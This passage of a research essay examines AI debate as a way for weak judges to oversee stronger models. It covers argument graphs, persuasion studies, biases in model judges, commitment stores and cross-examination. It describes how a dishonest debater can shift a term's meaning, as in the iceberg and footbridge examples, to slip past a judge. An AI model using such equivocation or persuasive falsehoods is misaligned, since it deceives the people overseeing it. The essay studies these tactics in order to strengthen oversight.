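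Herbst and colleagues tested newer models on 49 kinds of graph problem, such as finding the shortest path between two points. They varied the numbering of the points, the arrangement of the links and the style of the text. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, scored about 88 per cent in three of the four styles and lower in the fourth, which imitated code for a machine-learning library. Smaller models were more sensitive to style, and the most sensitive were those that other researchers had trained specifically on graph problems. Their scores on a problem varied across the four styles with a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B.

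The specialised models had partly learned the quirks of their training data. One task was to match points from two groups, and the training graphs always gave the first group the lowest numbers. Performance dropped when Herbst and colleagues renumbered the points, although the graphs were otherwise identical. A model trained to judge debates from graphs could similarly learn to favour low-numbered claims if the honest side's claims usually had lower numbers in the training data.

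These problems involve only points and links, but each node in an argument graph also contains a sentence, and a capable reader can often infer the links from the sentences alone. Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, studied graphs with text in their nodes, such as networks of scientific papers and web pages. A model had to predict the category of one document from the document alone, from the document and an unordered sample of its neighbours, or from the document, its neighbours and an encoding of how they were connected. Average accuracy over six collections fell from 75.3 per cent with the document alone to 74.5 per cent with the neighbours added and 69.5 per cent with the encoding added as well.

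That result is a poor guide to debates. Xu and colleagues mostly used Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and supplied the structure partly as numbers through an added component they trained, not as a readable list. Two connected papers are often about the same subject, so the link adds little to their text. An argument's link can matter more, because whether a sentence supports or attacks a claim determines which side it helps. *Colorful Talks with Graphs* (2026) also gives reason for caution, because it suggests that stronger models may benefit more from detailed descriptions of structure, even though these make the prompt longer and more complex.

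The exact notation probably matters little for a strong model, provided that it is a common one and the order makes sense. A weak judge is more likely to make mistakes when the format is awkward, and scalable oversight is about weak judges. Researchers who compare graphs with prose should therefore try more than one way of writing the graph, because a single bad encoding could make graphs look useless.

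### Whether the judge needs a long exchange

Graphs should be most useful for long debates, in which replies to replies are hard to follow, but it is unclear whether a model needs such debates. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, adding the second level of arguments raised the formula's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, or two cases out of 2,186. It also raised the graph judge's accuracy slightly, but lowered the text judge's by more than a point.

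The difference may arise because every argument at depth one bears directly on the outcome, and its wording usually makes clear which side it favours. At depth two, an argument can attack an attack and so help the side it seems to criticise. The text judge had to work this out, while the graph judge could read it from the links. If this explanation is right, links may become more useful as debates get deeper, though that matters only if deeper debates are worth having.

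Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy, the critic, read it and decided whether to agree. The two then made speeches over two rounds, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the same judge saw the solution with only the proposer's defence, with only the critic's opening message, or with nothing added. The judge always saw the full problem.

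They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. In the table, the gain from a full debate is relative to hearing only the proposer's defence, and the gain from the critic's opening is relative to seeing only the solution.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from full debate (points) | Gain from critic's opening (points) |
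|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 2.3 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. For the three successful pairs, the judge's verdict after a full debate matched its verdict after the opening message alone in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Replacing the critic with a second independent proposer did not help on the code problems, so the benefit did not come simply from having more to read.

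The successful judges mainly stopped approving wrong solutions. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a programming task about building a tree with n nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than n, but the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case where the program would fail, the judge checked a tree with three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

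The critic had reduced a large question to a small one that the judge could settle, as Irving and colleagues hoped the whole exchange would do, but it took only one step. A solution with one objection makes a graph of two nodes and one link, which a judge can follow without a diagram. If most debates could stop there, judges would rarely have to follow a complicated argument.

There are reasons to doubt that they could, even apart from how easy code and logic are to check. No debater had to defend an answer it believed was false, and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. A debater trained to win might learn to answer the first objection with a convincing falsehood, and the honest side would then need another turn. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts of finished models and say that later speeches may still help in training.

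The gains also depended on the judge and its instructions. When the larger Qwen model judged the same code debates, the gain from a full debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger model was better at spotting wrong solutions without a critic. This may help to explain why the format made so little difference in the experiment by Han and colleagues, whose judge was the same model that had written the arguments. Simpler instructions for the smaller judge, without the warnings to be sceptical, cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because they improved its verdicts on the proposer's defence alone by 8 points and barely changed its verdicts on debates. Researchers comparing graphs with prose could easily mistake an effect like this for an effect of the format.

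In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges did much less independent checking once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues found independent checking in 67 per cent of the correct verdicts that gpt-oss-20B reached from the solution alone, but in only 16 per cent of those it reached after the critic's opening. Among the successful judges, the rate stayed the same or rose, ending at 97 per cent or higher.

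In one of gpt-oss-20B's failures, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was 0. The judge responded with a table of checks. In the row for 0, it wrote that the program treated 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such rule and would have printed 4. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence. It had the right claim, linked to the right part of the solution, and wrote its own reasoning in a structured form, but it did not compare the claim with the code.

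## Whether structure weakens persuasive style

Without changing the claims in an argument, a debater can write at greater length, sound more certain or turn the evidence into a story. One argument for graphs is that these choices have less effect when the judge sees only short claims and links. If so, rewriting one side's case in a more persuasive style should change the verdict less for a judge reading a graph than for one reading prose. This may not improve verdicts, because persuasiveness can also help the honest side, as it did when Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters for it.

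Style can still get into a graph, most obviously through the wording of each claim. Claim 6 in the footbridge table is that people have walked across the bridge for sixty years. If A had written "Families have crossed the bridge safely for sixty years", the graph would have the same shape, but "safely" would assume part of what A has to prove. A could also influence the judge by choosing what to list. For example, A could split the inspection into three claims: that an engineer inspected the bridge, that the engineer was qualified and that the steel had no cracks. The top claim would then appear to have three supporting claims instead of one. If a formula calculates the verdict, a claim that sounds authoritative may also start with a higher base score. A neutral editor could remove some of this, but might also remove useful hedges.

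### What persuades people in conversation

Some of the best recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

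In a second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited how much and how fast the AI systems could write. The systems normally produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Without limits, the systems beat debaters who had practised against them by 4.1 points. When the systems were limited to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the difference was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

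So length and speed together made a large difference, but the number of claims may explain most of it. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, sorted by type of persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did. These are correlations, and they don't show why more claims would persuade. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include something that appeals to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

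Confidence and storytelling seem to have mattered less. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both did not reduce the AI systems' lead. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues linked a language model's advantage over people to one kind of emphatic wording.

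These results weaken the case for graphs. A graph can leave out emphatic words and anecdotes, but it still contains all 37 claims. A scoring formula could even give their number more weight. Under DF-QuAD, twelve supporting claims with a strength of 0.1 each combine to 0.72, and 37 of them combine to 0.98.

People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A judge could not tell from a graph which claims were false, although the graph might help an opponent find and challenge them.

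Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, which is the main reason to be careful about applying the results to debate. The policy questions also had no correct answer. The AI systems were instructed to persuade people with information, so the results are little evidence of what a system could achieve with emotional or dramatic prose.

### What model judges reward

By 2023, researchers had already reported that language models used as judges favoured long answers and gave too much weight to style and grammar. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 newer models rate 631 whole debate speeches from 1 to 5. The speeches averaged about 600 words, and each already had ratings from 15 people.

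Larger models mostly ranked the speeches in a similar order to people, but they scored machine-written ones much lower. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, may have flowed better than other automated speeches but contained weaker arguments. Qwen-2.5-72B, one of the judges that agreed best with people, gave the GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings, although both the model and the people gave human experts about 4. People may have been more forgiving of weak arguments in fluent prose. But the model may instead have marked the speeches down for sounding artificial, which would also be a reaction to style.

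Several strong judges rated speeches by the newer GPT-4.1 above those of human expert debaters. The speeches may have contained better arguments, or they may have been written in a style that other models rate highly. The study can't separate these explanations, because the speeches differed in both wording and arguments.

More direct evidence comes from Agarwal and Khanna (2025), who found that confident, verbose reasoning could persuade language models to accept falsehoods, according to *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). The same weakness could inflate the base scores used to compute a verdict.

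An obvious safeguard is to ask the model to score the logic and ignore the presentation. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 models compare pairs of arguments separately on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Logical quality meant whether the premises were acceptable and supported the conclusion. Rhetorical quality included credibility, emotional appeal and clarity, and dialectical quality meant whether the argument helped to resolve the disagreement. The best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 with human choices, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

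That is a moderate result, and it is hard to know how much better a model could do, because only one person judged each pair. Agreement with people also would not prove that a model had ignored style, because style may have influenced the people too when they tried to judge logic. Ocampo and colleagues did not test what happens when an argument's wording changes but its logic stays the same.

### Scoring attacks instead of whole debates

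In *GRASP*, Diganta Misra and colleagues take the idea further. They argue that a model asked to rank a whole debate may confuse its structure with tone, length and other aspects of style. They propose asking the model only how strongly one argument attacks another, then using a formula to produce the ranking.

The StructDebate dataset is built from 50 policy motions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies. Five language models wrote the arguments. In one setting, they wrote 40 arguments on each motion independently. In the other, a model debated itself over ten turns and produced 20 arguments. Six different models then acted as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Scout and MiMo V2 Flash.

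Each judge ranked the arguments directly from the text. Each also scored every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first attacked the second. With 40 arguments, that means 1,560 scores. The formula gives every argument a starting strength of 1 and repeatedly updates it to

(1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

until the strengths settle. The attack on an argument is the sum of its attackers' scores, each multiplied by the attacker's own strength. Its defence comes from arguments that attack those attackers.

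Suppose an argument has one attacker, with a score of 0.8. If nothing attacks the attacker, the argument has a strength of 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. If a third argument attacks the attacker with a score of 0.5, the attacker's strength falls to 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The original argument also gains a defence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its strength rises to 1.24 / 1.53, or about 0.81. The third argument therefore helps the original both by weakening its attacker and by adding to its defence.

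The next table shows how well the judges' rankings agreed with each other, measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, like Spearman's.

| How the judges ranked the arguments | Independent arguments | Debates in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Directly, with the criterion explained | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| By scoring attacks for the formula | 0.623 | 0.626 |

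Two judges who ranked the independent arguments directly put about 67 per cent of pairs in the same order. With the formula, this rose to about 81 per cent.

The middle row tests whether instructions alone would have been enough. Misra and colleagues told the judges to rank an argument higher if other arguments had answered its attackers, and to ignore truth, persuasiveness, rhetorical polish and writing style. Agreement rose slightly for the independent arguments but almost disappeared for the debates. The judges may have understood the criterion but been unable to keep track of so many attacks at once, so this result doesn't show that style was still influencing them. The models tested by Sanayei and colleagues similarly struggled to apply a formula's ranking without seeing the links.

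The higher agreement is an advantage if the aim is a repeatable ranking. There is also some evidence that the attack scores reflect human judgment. On debate pages written by people, a slightly different set of six models gave an average score of 0.76 to the objection that an editor had paired with a point, and 0.38 to other arguments about the same point.

But the judges could agree because they share a mistake, and policy motions have no answer key to check the rankings against. Some of the gain may also come from averaging. In the larger debates, an argument's strength depends on dozens of scores, so random differences between judges partly cancel out. Asking the same judges which argument in each pair was better overall, and combining those answers, would have tested this. If agreement rose just as much, the number of judgements would matter more than the focus on attacks.

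An example in *GRASP* shows how judges can agree on a questionable ranking. The motion was to give young people's votes more weight in elections, and one argument in favour was that blockchain could run such a system securely. When the six judges ranked the 40 arguments directly, they placed this one between 17th and 39th. The formula, applied to each judge's attack scores, placed it between first and third every time.

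Misra and colleagues interpret cases like this as arguments whose importance comes from their position in the debate. A less flattering explanation is that the argument does not address the main dispute. The argument is that weighted voting could work, not that it would be fair, so opponents have little reason to contradict it. GPT-5.2 found only weak attacks on it, averaging 0.17. The formula's rankings also correlated at about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so an argument that drew little attack usually ranked highly.

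The experiment provides even less evidence about persuasive style, because the dataset contained hardly any. The writers were prompted to be "plain, analytical" and to avoid rhetorical flourish and metaphor. This makes attacks easier to study, but it means neither method was tested on eloquent falsehoods. The judges who scored attacks also read the full wording of both arguments, so a persuasive style could have influenced those scores if the dataset had included it.

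Misra and colleagues also compared the formula's scores with people's votes on which side was more convincing in 5,717 debates. The side with the higher total score won the vote 49.3 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The difference in scores had a correlation of −0.009 with the margin of the vote. Misra and colleagues take this as support for their view that structural strength and persuasiveness differ.

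A score that is unrelated to persuasiveness isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since random numbers would also be unrelated to it. If people respond to good arguments at all, a sound measure of argument strength should correlate at least slightly with their votes. The lack of any correlation may also reflect a poor graph, because the attack scores in this test came from RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model trained to detect contradictions, and not from the six judges. Every other formula in the test also performed at about chance level.

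### Debaters who had to quote each other

Rules about what debaters write might reduce the influence of style before the judge reads the debate. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on six policy motions, using ten language models from 2024 and early 2025. Their prompts required debaters to set out distinct claims in their opening speeches, label the support for each as evidence or principle, and explain how the support led to the claim. In the second round, debaters had to quote the exact claim they were answering. In the final speech, they had to identify the main disagreements and compare the arguments on each.

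After each speech, the debater privately gave its probability of winning. Two well-calibrated opponents should give probabilities that average about 50 per cent, since they should add up to about 100. Instead, the average rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 at the end. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides finished with a probability of at least 75 per cent.

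The models became overconfident even in debates against an identical copy, where their average confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When Prasad and Nguyen explicitly told the models that their chance of winning was 50 per cent, average confidence started at 50.0 per cent and still rose to 57.1. Asking the models to consider how their opponent might win seems to have helped more than the rules about claims and quotations. With that prompt, confidence rose only from 67.0 to 70.1 per cent.

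The study included no unstructured debates for comparison, so the rules may have reduced overconfidence, but they did not remove it. This overconfidence is a problem for Irving and colleagues' suggestion that debaters state their confidence in each point. A graph could record those numbers, but a judge would have little reason to trust them if debaters grow more confident whatever their opponents say. The evidence is indirect because the models estimated their chance of winning, not the chance that a particular claim was true.

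The study also can't show whether the rules made the debates easier to judge. AI judges disagreed about who had won, and the same judge could give different verdicts on the same debate, even though the judging instructions emphasised direct quotation, evidence, logic and unanswered points. The side opposing the motion won about 70 per cent of the time, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics.

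### Testing wording and format together

None of these experiments changes both the wording and the format. Han and colleagues compared prose with a graph, but they did not vary how persuasive the arguments were.

A better test would use debates about questions with known answers, with each argument written in a plain and a persuasive version. Both versions would contain the same claims, evidence and hedges, and independent readers would check that they meant the same thing. Each judge would see one version, either as prose or as a graph. The graph would have to keep the wording of the version it came from, because otherwise a difference between the formats could be due to the rewording.

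Only one side at a time should get the persuasive wording, because if both did, the effects might cancel out even though each was large. Giving the wording to the side arguing for the wrong answer in some debates and the right answer in others would show whether reading a graph makes judges harder to mislead or just less responsive to good advocacy.

Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time with plain wording in either format. Persuasive wording for the wrong side lowers this to 60 per cent in prose but only to 66 per cent in a graph. The graph would then remove 6 of the 10 points of harm. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 1,900 independent verdicts in each of the four conditions. That is a lot to collect from human judges, but researchers could collect that many cheaply from language models.

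A graph whose claims a neutral editor has rewritten in plain language would also be worth adding. If judges resist persuasion only in that version, the editing would be responsible, and the same editor could have rewritten the prose instead. Comparing the edited graph with plain prose would show whether the graph adds anything beyond the editing.

The number of claims seemed to matter a lot in the policy conversations, so a separate version of the test should vary it while keeping the style the same. A graph might help a judge notice that twenty claims make only three different points. It might also make a weak case look well supported, because each extra claim would appear as another reason to accept the case.

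## Shifting meanings and holding debaters to their words

Short, explicit claims are meant to stop debaters from evading objections, but debaters can still change what the words mean. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, dishonest debaters made specific claims, as the rules required, then reinterpreted them when someone objected. Barnes and colleagues noticed this particularly after they introduced recursion, the rule that each new round is about one disputed claim from the previous round.

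A debater who wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X is ambiguous between X₁, which is true but does not imply Y, and X₂, which implies Y but is false. The debater defends X₁ when the opponent disputes X, and relies on X₂ when the opponent disputes the step from X to Y. Each defence sounds reasonable, but neither reading makes the whole argument work. Philosophers call this equivocation. Barnes and colleagues compare it to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

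The word "between" could serve this purpose in the prime-counting debate. If the numbers "between 5 and 10" include 5, two of them are prime, but the total counts 5 twice because the lower range also includes it. If they exclude 5, only one is prime.

One question would settle that case. Harder cases involve concepts that take so much text to explain that several readings remain after the debaters have written as much as the judge can read. A dishonest debater can then choose whichever reading best answers the latest objection. The judge can't rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because the honest debater's short claims will be ambiguous too.

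### What an iceberg displaces

Barnes and colleagues met this problem in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. Debater A argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement here means the volume of water an object pushes aside.

To illustrate the mistake, suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and the air weighs nothing. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 900 millilitres. At first the ice displaces 700 of these and the air bubble displaces the other 200. When the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the ice sinks until it displaces 900 millilitres by itself. The ice displaces more than before, but the total is the same, so the water level does not change.

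A's argument works only if "the iceberg" means two different things. If debater B denies that the water will spill, A can say that "the iceberg" includes the air, since the water would certainly rise if the whole object displaced more. If B denies that the iceberg displaces more, A can say that "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, which does displace more.

B could correctly point out that A's conclusion depends on the total displacement, while A is now defending a claim about the ice alone. But the judge has to compare two parts of the debate to see this, and such explanations did not seem to work reliably.

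The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also refer to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the displacement that the iceberg's weight causes. Weight could mean mass times gravity, or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting buoyancy in air. The iceberg displaces air as well as water. Combining these choices gives as many as 18 readings, though some make little sense. Barnes and colleagues considered displacement a fairly simple idea and expected much more trouble with unfamiliar ideas.

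### Why dividing an argument makes this easier

If a question is too big for the judge, the debaters have to narrow it to a part the judge can handle, which can remove the text that fixed that part's meaning. In A's full argument, the words "so the water spills over" show that the displacement has to be the total. If the next round is only about whether the iceberg's displacement increases, a judge who concentrates on that round no longer sees those words, and the reading that covers only the ice seems natural. A can then win the round, and therefore the whole debate, with a statement that is true under that reading.

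An argument graph can hide the same shift even if it shows every claim at once. In the footbridge table, claim 2 is that an engineer "inspected it in March and found no cracks in the steel". "It" could mean the whole bridge or just the steelwork. If B asks whether the engineer examined the piers, A can reply that the claim was only about the steel. But the claim is good support for reopening the bridge only if the engineer inspected all of it. Because the label in the node never changes, a judge may read "it" one way when checking the claim and another way when checking the link. A formula would not reveal the problem either, since it uses only the scores and links.

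OpenAI's rules also let debaters number a piece of text and cite it later by that number, which was guaranteed to refer to exactly the same text. This saved space and prevented misquotation, but any ambiguity in the text remained each time a debater cited it.

Debaters can equivocate in prose too, and Barnes and colleagues did not count how often it happened in each format. Their structured rules also imposed a 250-character limit, so some of the ambiguity may have come from brevity rather than from dividing the argument. A graph with longer claims might be less ambiguous, but it would take longer to read.

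### Keeping a record of what each side has said

Argumentation theorists have a more systematic way of holding people to their statements, called a commitment store. It is a running public record of what each party to a dialogue has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the idea in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Jim Mackenzie developed it further, as did Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995).

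*Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective* (Van Laar, 2001) gives a set of rules closely related to Walton and Krabbe's, in which a proponent defends a thesis and an opponent doubts it. The table shows how the main moves affect the record.

| Move | Effect |
|---|---|
| The proponent gives reasons for a claim | The reasons enter the proponent's store, together with the step "if these reasons hold, so does the claim" |
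| The opponent concedes a claim | The claim enters the opponent's store |
| The opponent challenges a claim | Neither store changes, but the proponent must now argue for the claim |
| A party withdraws a claim | The claim leaves that party's store |

The proponent's store contains the thesis from the start. The proponent loses by withdrawing it, and the opponent loses by conceding it. When the proponent gives an argument, the opponent must challenge part of it, object to its wording or concede the thesis. Rules like these would have prevented much of the evasion in OpenAI's free-text debates, where a debater could answer a question with another question. When a debater argues from X to Y, the rules also put both X and the step from X to Y on the record, so the debater cannot later deny having relied on that step.

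However, the store contains sentences, and a sentence's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* (Van Laar, 1998) illustrates the problem with an example from Hamblin. The proponent argues that all acts prescribed by law are obligatory, that failing to do something obligatory deserves disapproval, and that failing to do what the law prescribes therefore deserves disapproval. An opponent might reasonably concede both premises. The conclusion follows from them by ordinary logic, so if she rejects it, she looks inconsistent on the record.

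She has not really contradicted herself. She accepted the first premise because "obligatory" can mean legally required, and the second because it can mean morally required. But in one of Walton and Krabbe's systems and three of Mackenzie's, she has no move for saying so, and the proponent wins easily despite being the one who shifted the word's meaning. The same could happen to an honest debater who concedes a claim that is true in one sense if the opponent then uses it in another.

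Van Laar also explains that double meanings are more dangerous when the two senses are close. Nobody confuses the bank of a river with a bank that holds money. The legal and moral senses of "obligatory" are closer, and a general sense covers both, so people switch between them without noticing. The displacement of the ice and the displacement of the whole iceberg are similarly close.

Even a neutral record-keeper would have to make some of these decisions. Macagno and Walton (2017), in *Establishing Commitments Between Ambiguity and Misquotation*, argue that one has to deal with ambiguity before working out what a speaker is committed to. If a third party extracts claims from a prose debate, its interpretation becomes the debater's official commitment, whether or not the debater would accept it.

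### Objecting to a double meaning

According to Macagno's *Hamblin and Equivocation*, Hamblin thought that the parties should settle equivocation as a point of order. A point of order is an objection to how someone is conducting the discussion, not a further claim about its subject. Mackenzie turned this idea into a formal move called *Distinguo!*, Latin for "I distinguish".

In Hamblin's example, the opponent uses the move to make her own concessions more precise. She accepts that acts prescribed by law are legally obligatory, and that failing to do something morally obligatory deserves disapproval. These commitments no longer imply the conclusion. From then on, any statement that uses "obligatory" needs a label to show which sense applies.

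The proponent may still have a good case, but the distinction makes him choose a meaning and argue for it. He can argue that legal duties are moral duties too, or say that he meant "obligatory" in the general sense and defend both premises on that reading.

People can also draw distinctions in bad faith. In van Laar's example, an opponent concedes that Donald is a duck and that ducks are female, but doesn't want to accept that Donald is female. She says that she meant "duck" in a specific sense in the first sentence and in a general sense in the second. But anything that is a duck in the specific sense is also a duck in the general sense, so the conclusion still follows. The proponent needs to be able to appeal to how the meanings are related, or the opponent could escape any argument by inventing distinctions.

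In his later rules, van Laar lets the opponent object directly to the proponent's wording. The opponent must list the readings she sees and word each one clearly. If the objection stands, the proponent must restate the whole argument, replacing the ambiguous sentence wherever it occurs. The restated argument then replaces the proponent's old commitments. The proponent may not use the ambiguous sentence while the objection is in force.

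In the iceberg example, this rule would make A write either "the ice" or "the ice and air" everywhere the phrase appears. If A used the same reading throughout, one part of the argument would be false. If A switched readings, anyone reading the record could see that the parts did not connect. The opponent can also make the stronger accusation of equivocation, claiming that she will win whichever reading the proponent chooses. She has to withdraw the accusation if she loses.

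Like Barnes and colleagues, van Laar does not think debaters should automatically lose for being ambiguous, because speakers cannot foresee every way a listener might understand them. He discusses a Dutch case in which police arrested a man with a suspended licence who had been drinking. The man was walking beside his car, pushing it towards a parking lot with the engine running. He was driving in the wider sense that the law used but not in the strict sense, so someone could sincerely have argued that he was not driving.

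This approach requires someone who can decide whether a suggested reading is legitimate. Van Laar imagines a machine that tests this, and the opponent's reading counts as acceptable when the language itself doesn't settle the question. In AI debate the judge would presumably have to decide, and may not understand the concept at all. The honest debater would also have to write out the readings, and 18 of them would not fit into 250 characters. The rule should work well when a word has two or three clear senses, but in those cases a simple question from the judge would probably be enough.

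### Recording an expert's commitments

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a dialogue system, uses a language model to keep a record of this kind and look for conflicts in it. A human expert states commitments and denials about a subject while the model questions them. The system saves each one as a separate entry on GitHub, a code-hosting site. When the model detects a possible conflict among entries, it proposes a "tension". The expert can withdraw an entry, refine it or reject the proposed conflict. If the expert accepts the conflict, the system also records the inference behind it.

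Allen tried this with an expert who had helped to edit PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from. The model extracted ten commitments from 350 words of the standard and raised seven challenges. By the end, the record contained 19 commitments and nine inferences. Some challenges were about vagueness that a dishonest debater could exploit. For instance, the standard defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, and one challenge was how this allowed for change. The expert answered that what counts as one entity depends on the context. The expert withdrew a commitment on another point after further questions showed that it was too simple.

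Six of the seven challenges matched design problems that the standard's developers had documented. This suggests that a language model can find unclear terms and get a cooperative speaker to clarify them. But there was only one session, with an expert who already knew the issues, and Allen presents it as an illustration, not an evaluation. The model may also miss some conflicts, and the expert would have no way of knowing.

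The expert wanted a coherent position and had the final say on whether two statements conflicted. A dishonest debater with the same authority could deny every conflict, so in a debate the judge would have to settle such disputes. The judge would then face the original problem, because whether two statements conflict depends on what they mean.

### Questioning an earlier copy

OpenAI's solution was cross-examination, which takes advantage of the fact that developers can copy an AI system. It has four steps.

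1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer from the opponent and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from the moment just after it wrote that text. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing what happened later in the debate.
3. The debater can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and the copies cannot communicate with each other.
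4. The debater uses the answers to decide what to dispute, and can show the judge one question and answer in place of an argument.

The earlier copy has to pick a reading without seeing which part of its argument is under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient one, as the current opponent can. The questioning also happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to show.

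In the iceberg debate, B could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The table shows how B would use the answers.

| Most common answer | What B does next |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Accepts that the ice displaces more, but disputes that the water spills over, because that requires the total displacement to increase |
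| Ice and air | Disputes that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking |
| Neither, or no clear answer | Rephrases the question, and shows the judge the evasion if it continues |

If the dishonest debater's copies answer consistently, the flaw stays in one place, where the honest debater can attack it. If they contradict each other, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If a copy declines to say whether a claim is true, the dishonest debater cannot easily rely on that claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

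A commitment store preserves what a debater wrote, while cross-examination gets the debater to explain what it meant before it has a reason to change its mind. This doesn't require a graph, since a judge could read the quoted answers in a prose transcript. The judges in the New York University debates could already ask debaters what they meant, but the people who answered had seen the whole debate up to that point.

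### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues also claim that cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Computer scientists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

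The reason is the same ambiguity as in the iceberg debate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims a false result for a computation of 2ⁿ steps and says what state the computer was in halfway through. The debaters then halve the disputed part each round, as in the prime-counting problem, until they disagree about a single step.

This works only if the debaters can write out each state exactly. If a state is longer than the whole transcript, they can only describe it, and one description may fit many states. In the first round, the honest debater can still work out which half to dispute. The halfway state that follows from the start must differ somewhere from the one that leads to the false result, and the honest debater can ask about that point. But in later rounds, the beginning and end of the disputed section are vague as well. There may be exponentially many readings that fit one half or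 the other, even though none fits both, and no practical number of questions will isolate the error.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the game about any single bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, the dishonest debater has in effect written out every state in advance, and the halving method works again. At the final step, which involves only a few bits, the dishonest debater can either keep the values its early copies gave, which lets the judge see a wrong step, or change one and contradict the copies.

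The argument assumes that the honest debater knows how the dishonest debater's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by treating the two debaters as copies of the same system, so each knows whatever the other knows. In practice, a model that has spent its effort on its own case might know much less about its opponent's. The proof also requires debaters to find errors in exponentially large objects, which real debaters cannot do, so a long argument could contain a flaw that neither side can locate.

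*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for a different procedure, in which one debater carries out a computation step by step and the other points to an alleged error for the judge to check. Nobody questions an earlier copy, and the results concern PSPACE, not NEXP. The main theorem is that the number of queries the judge must make grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. This is encouraging for judges with little time, but the steps in these computations are exact, so the theorem doesn't apply to claims whose meaning can shift.

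### How much OpenAI tested

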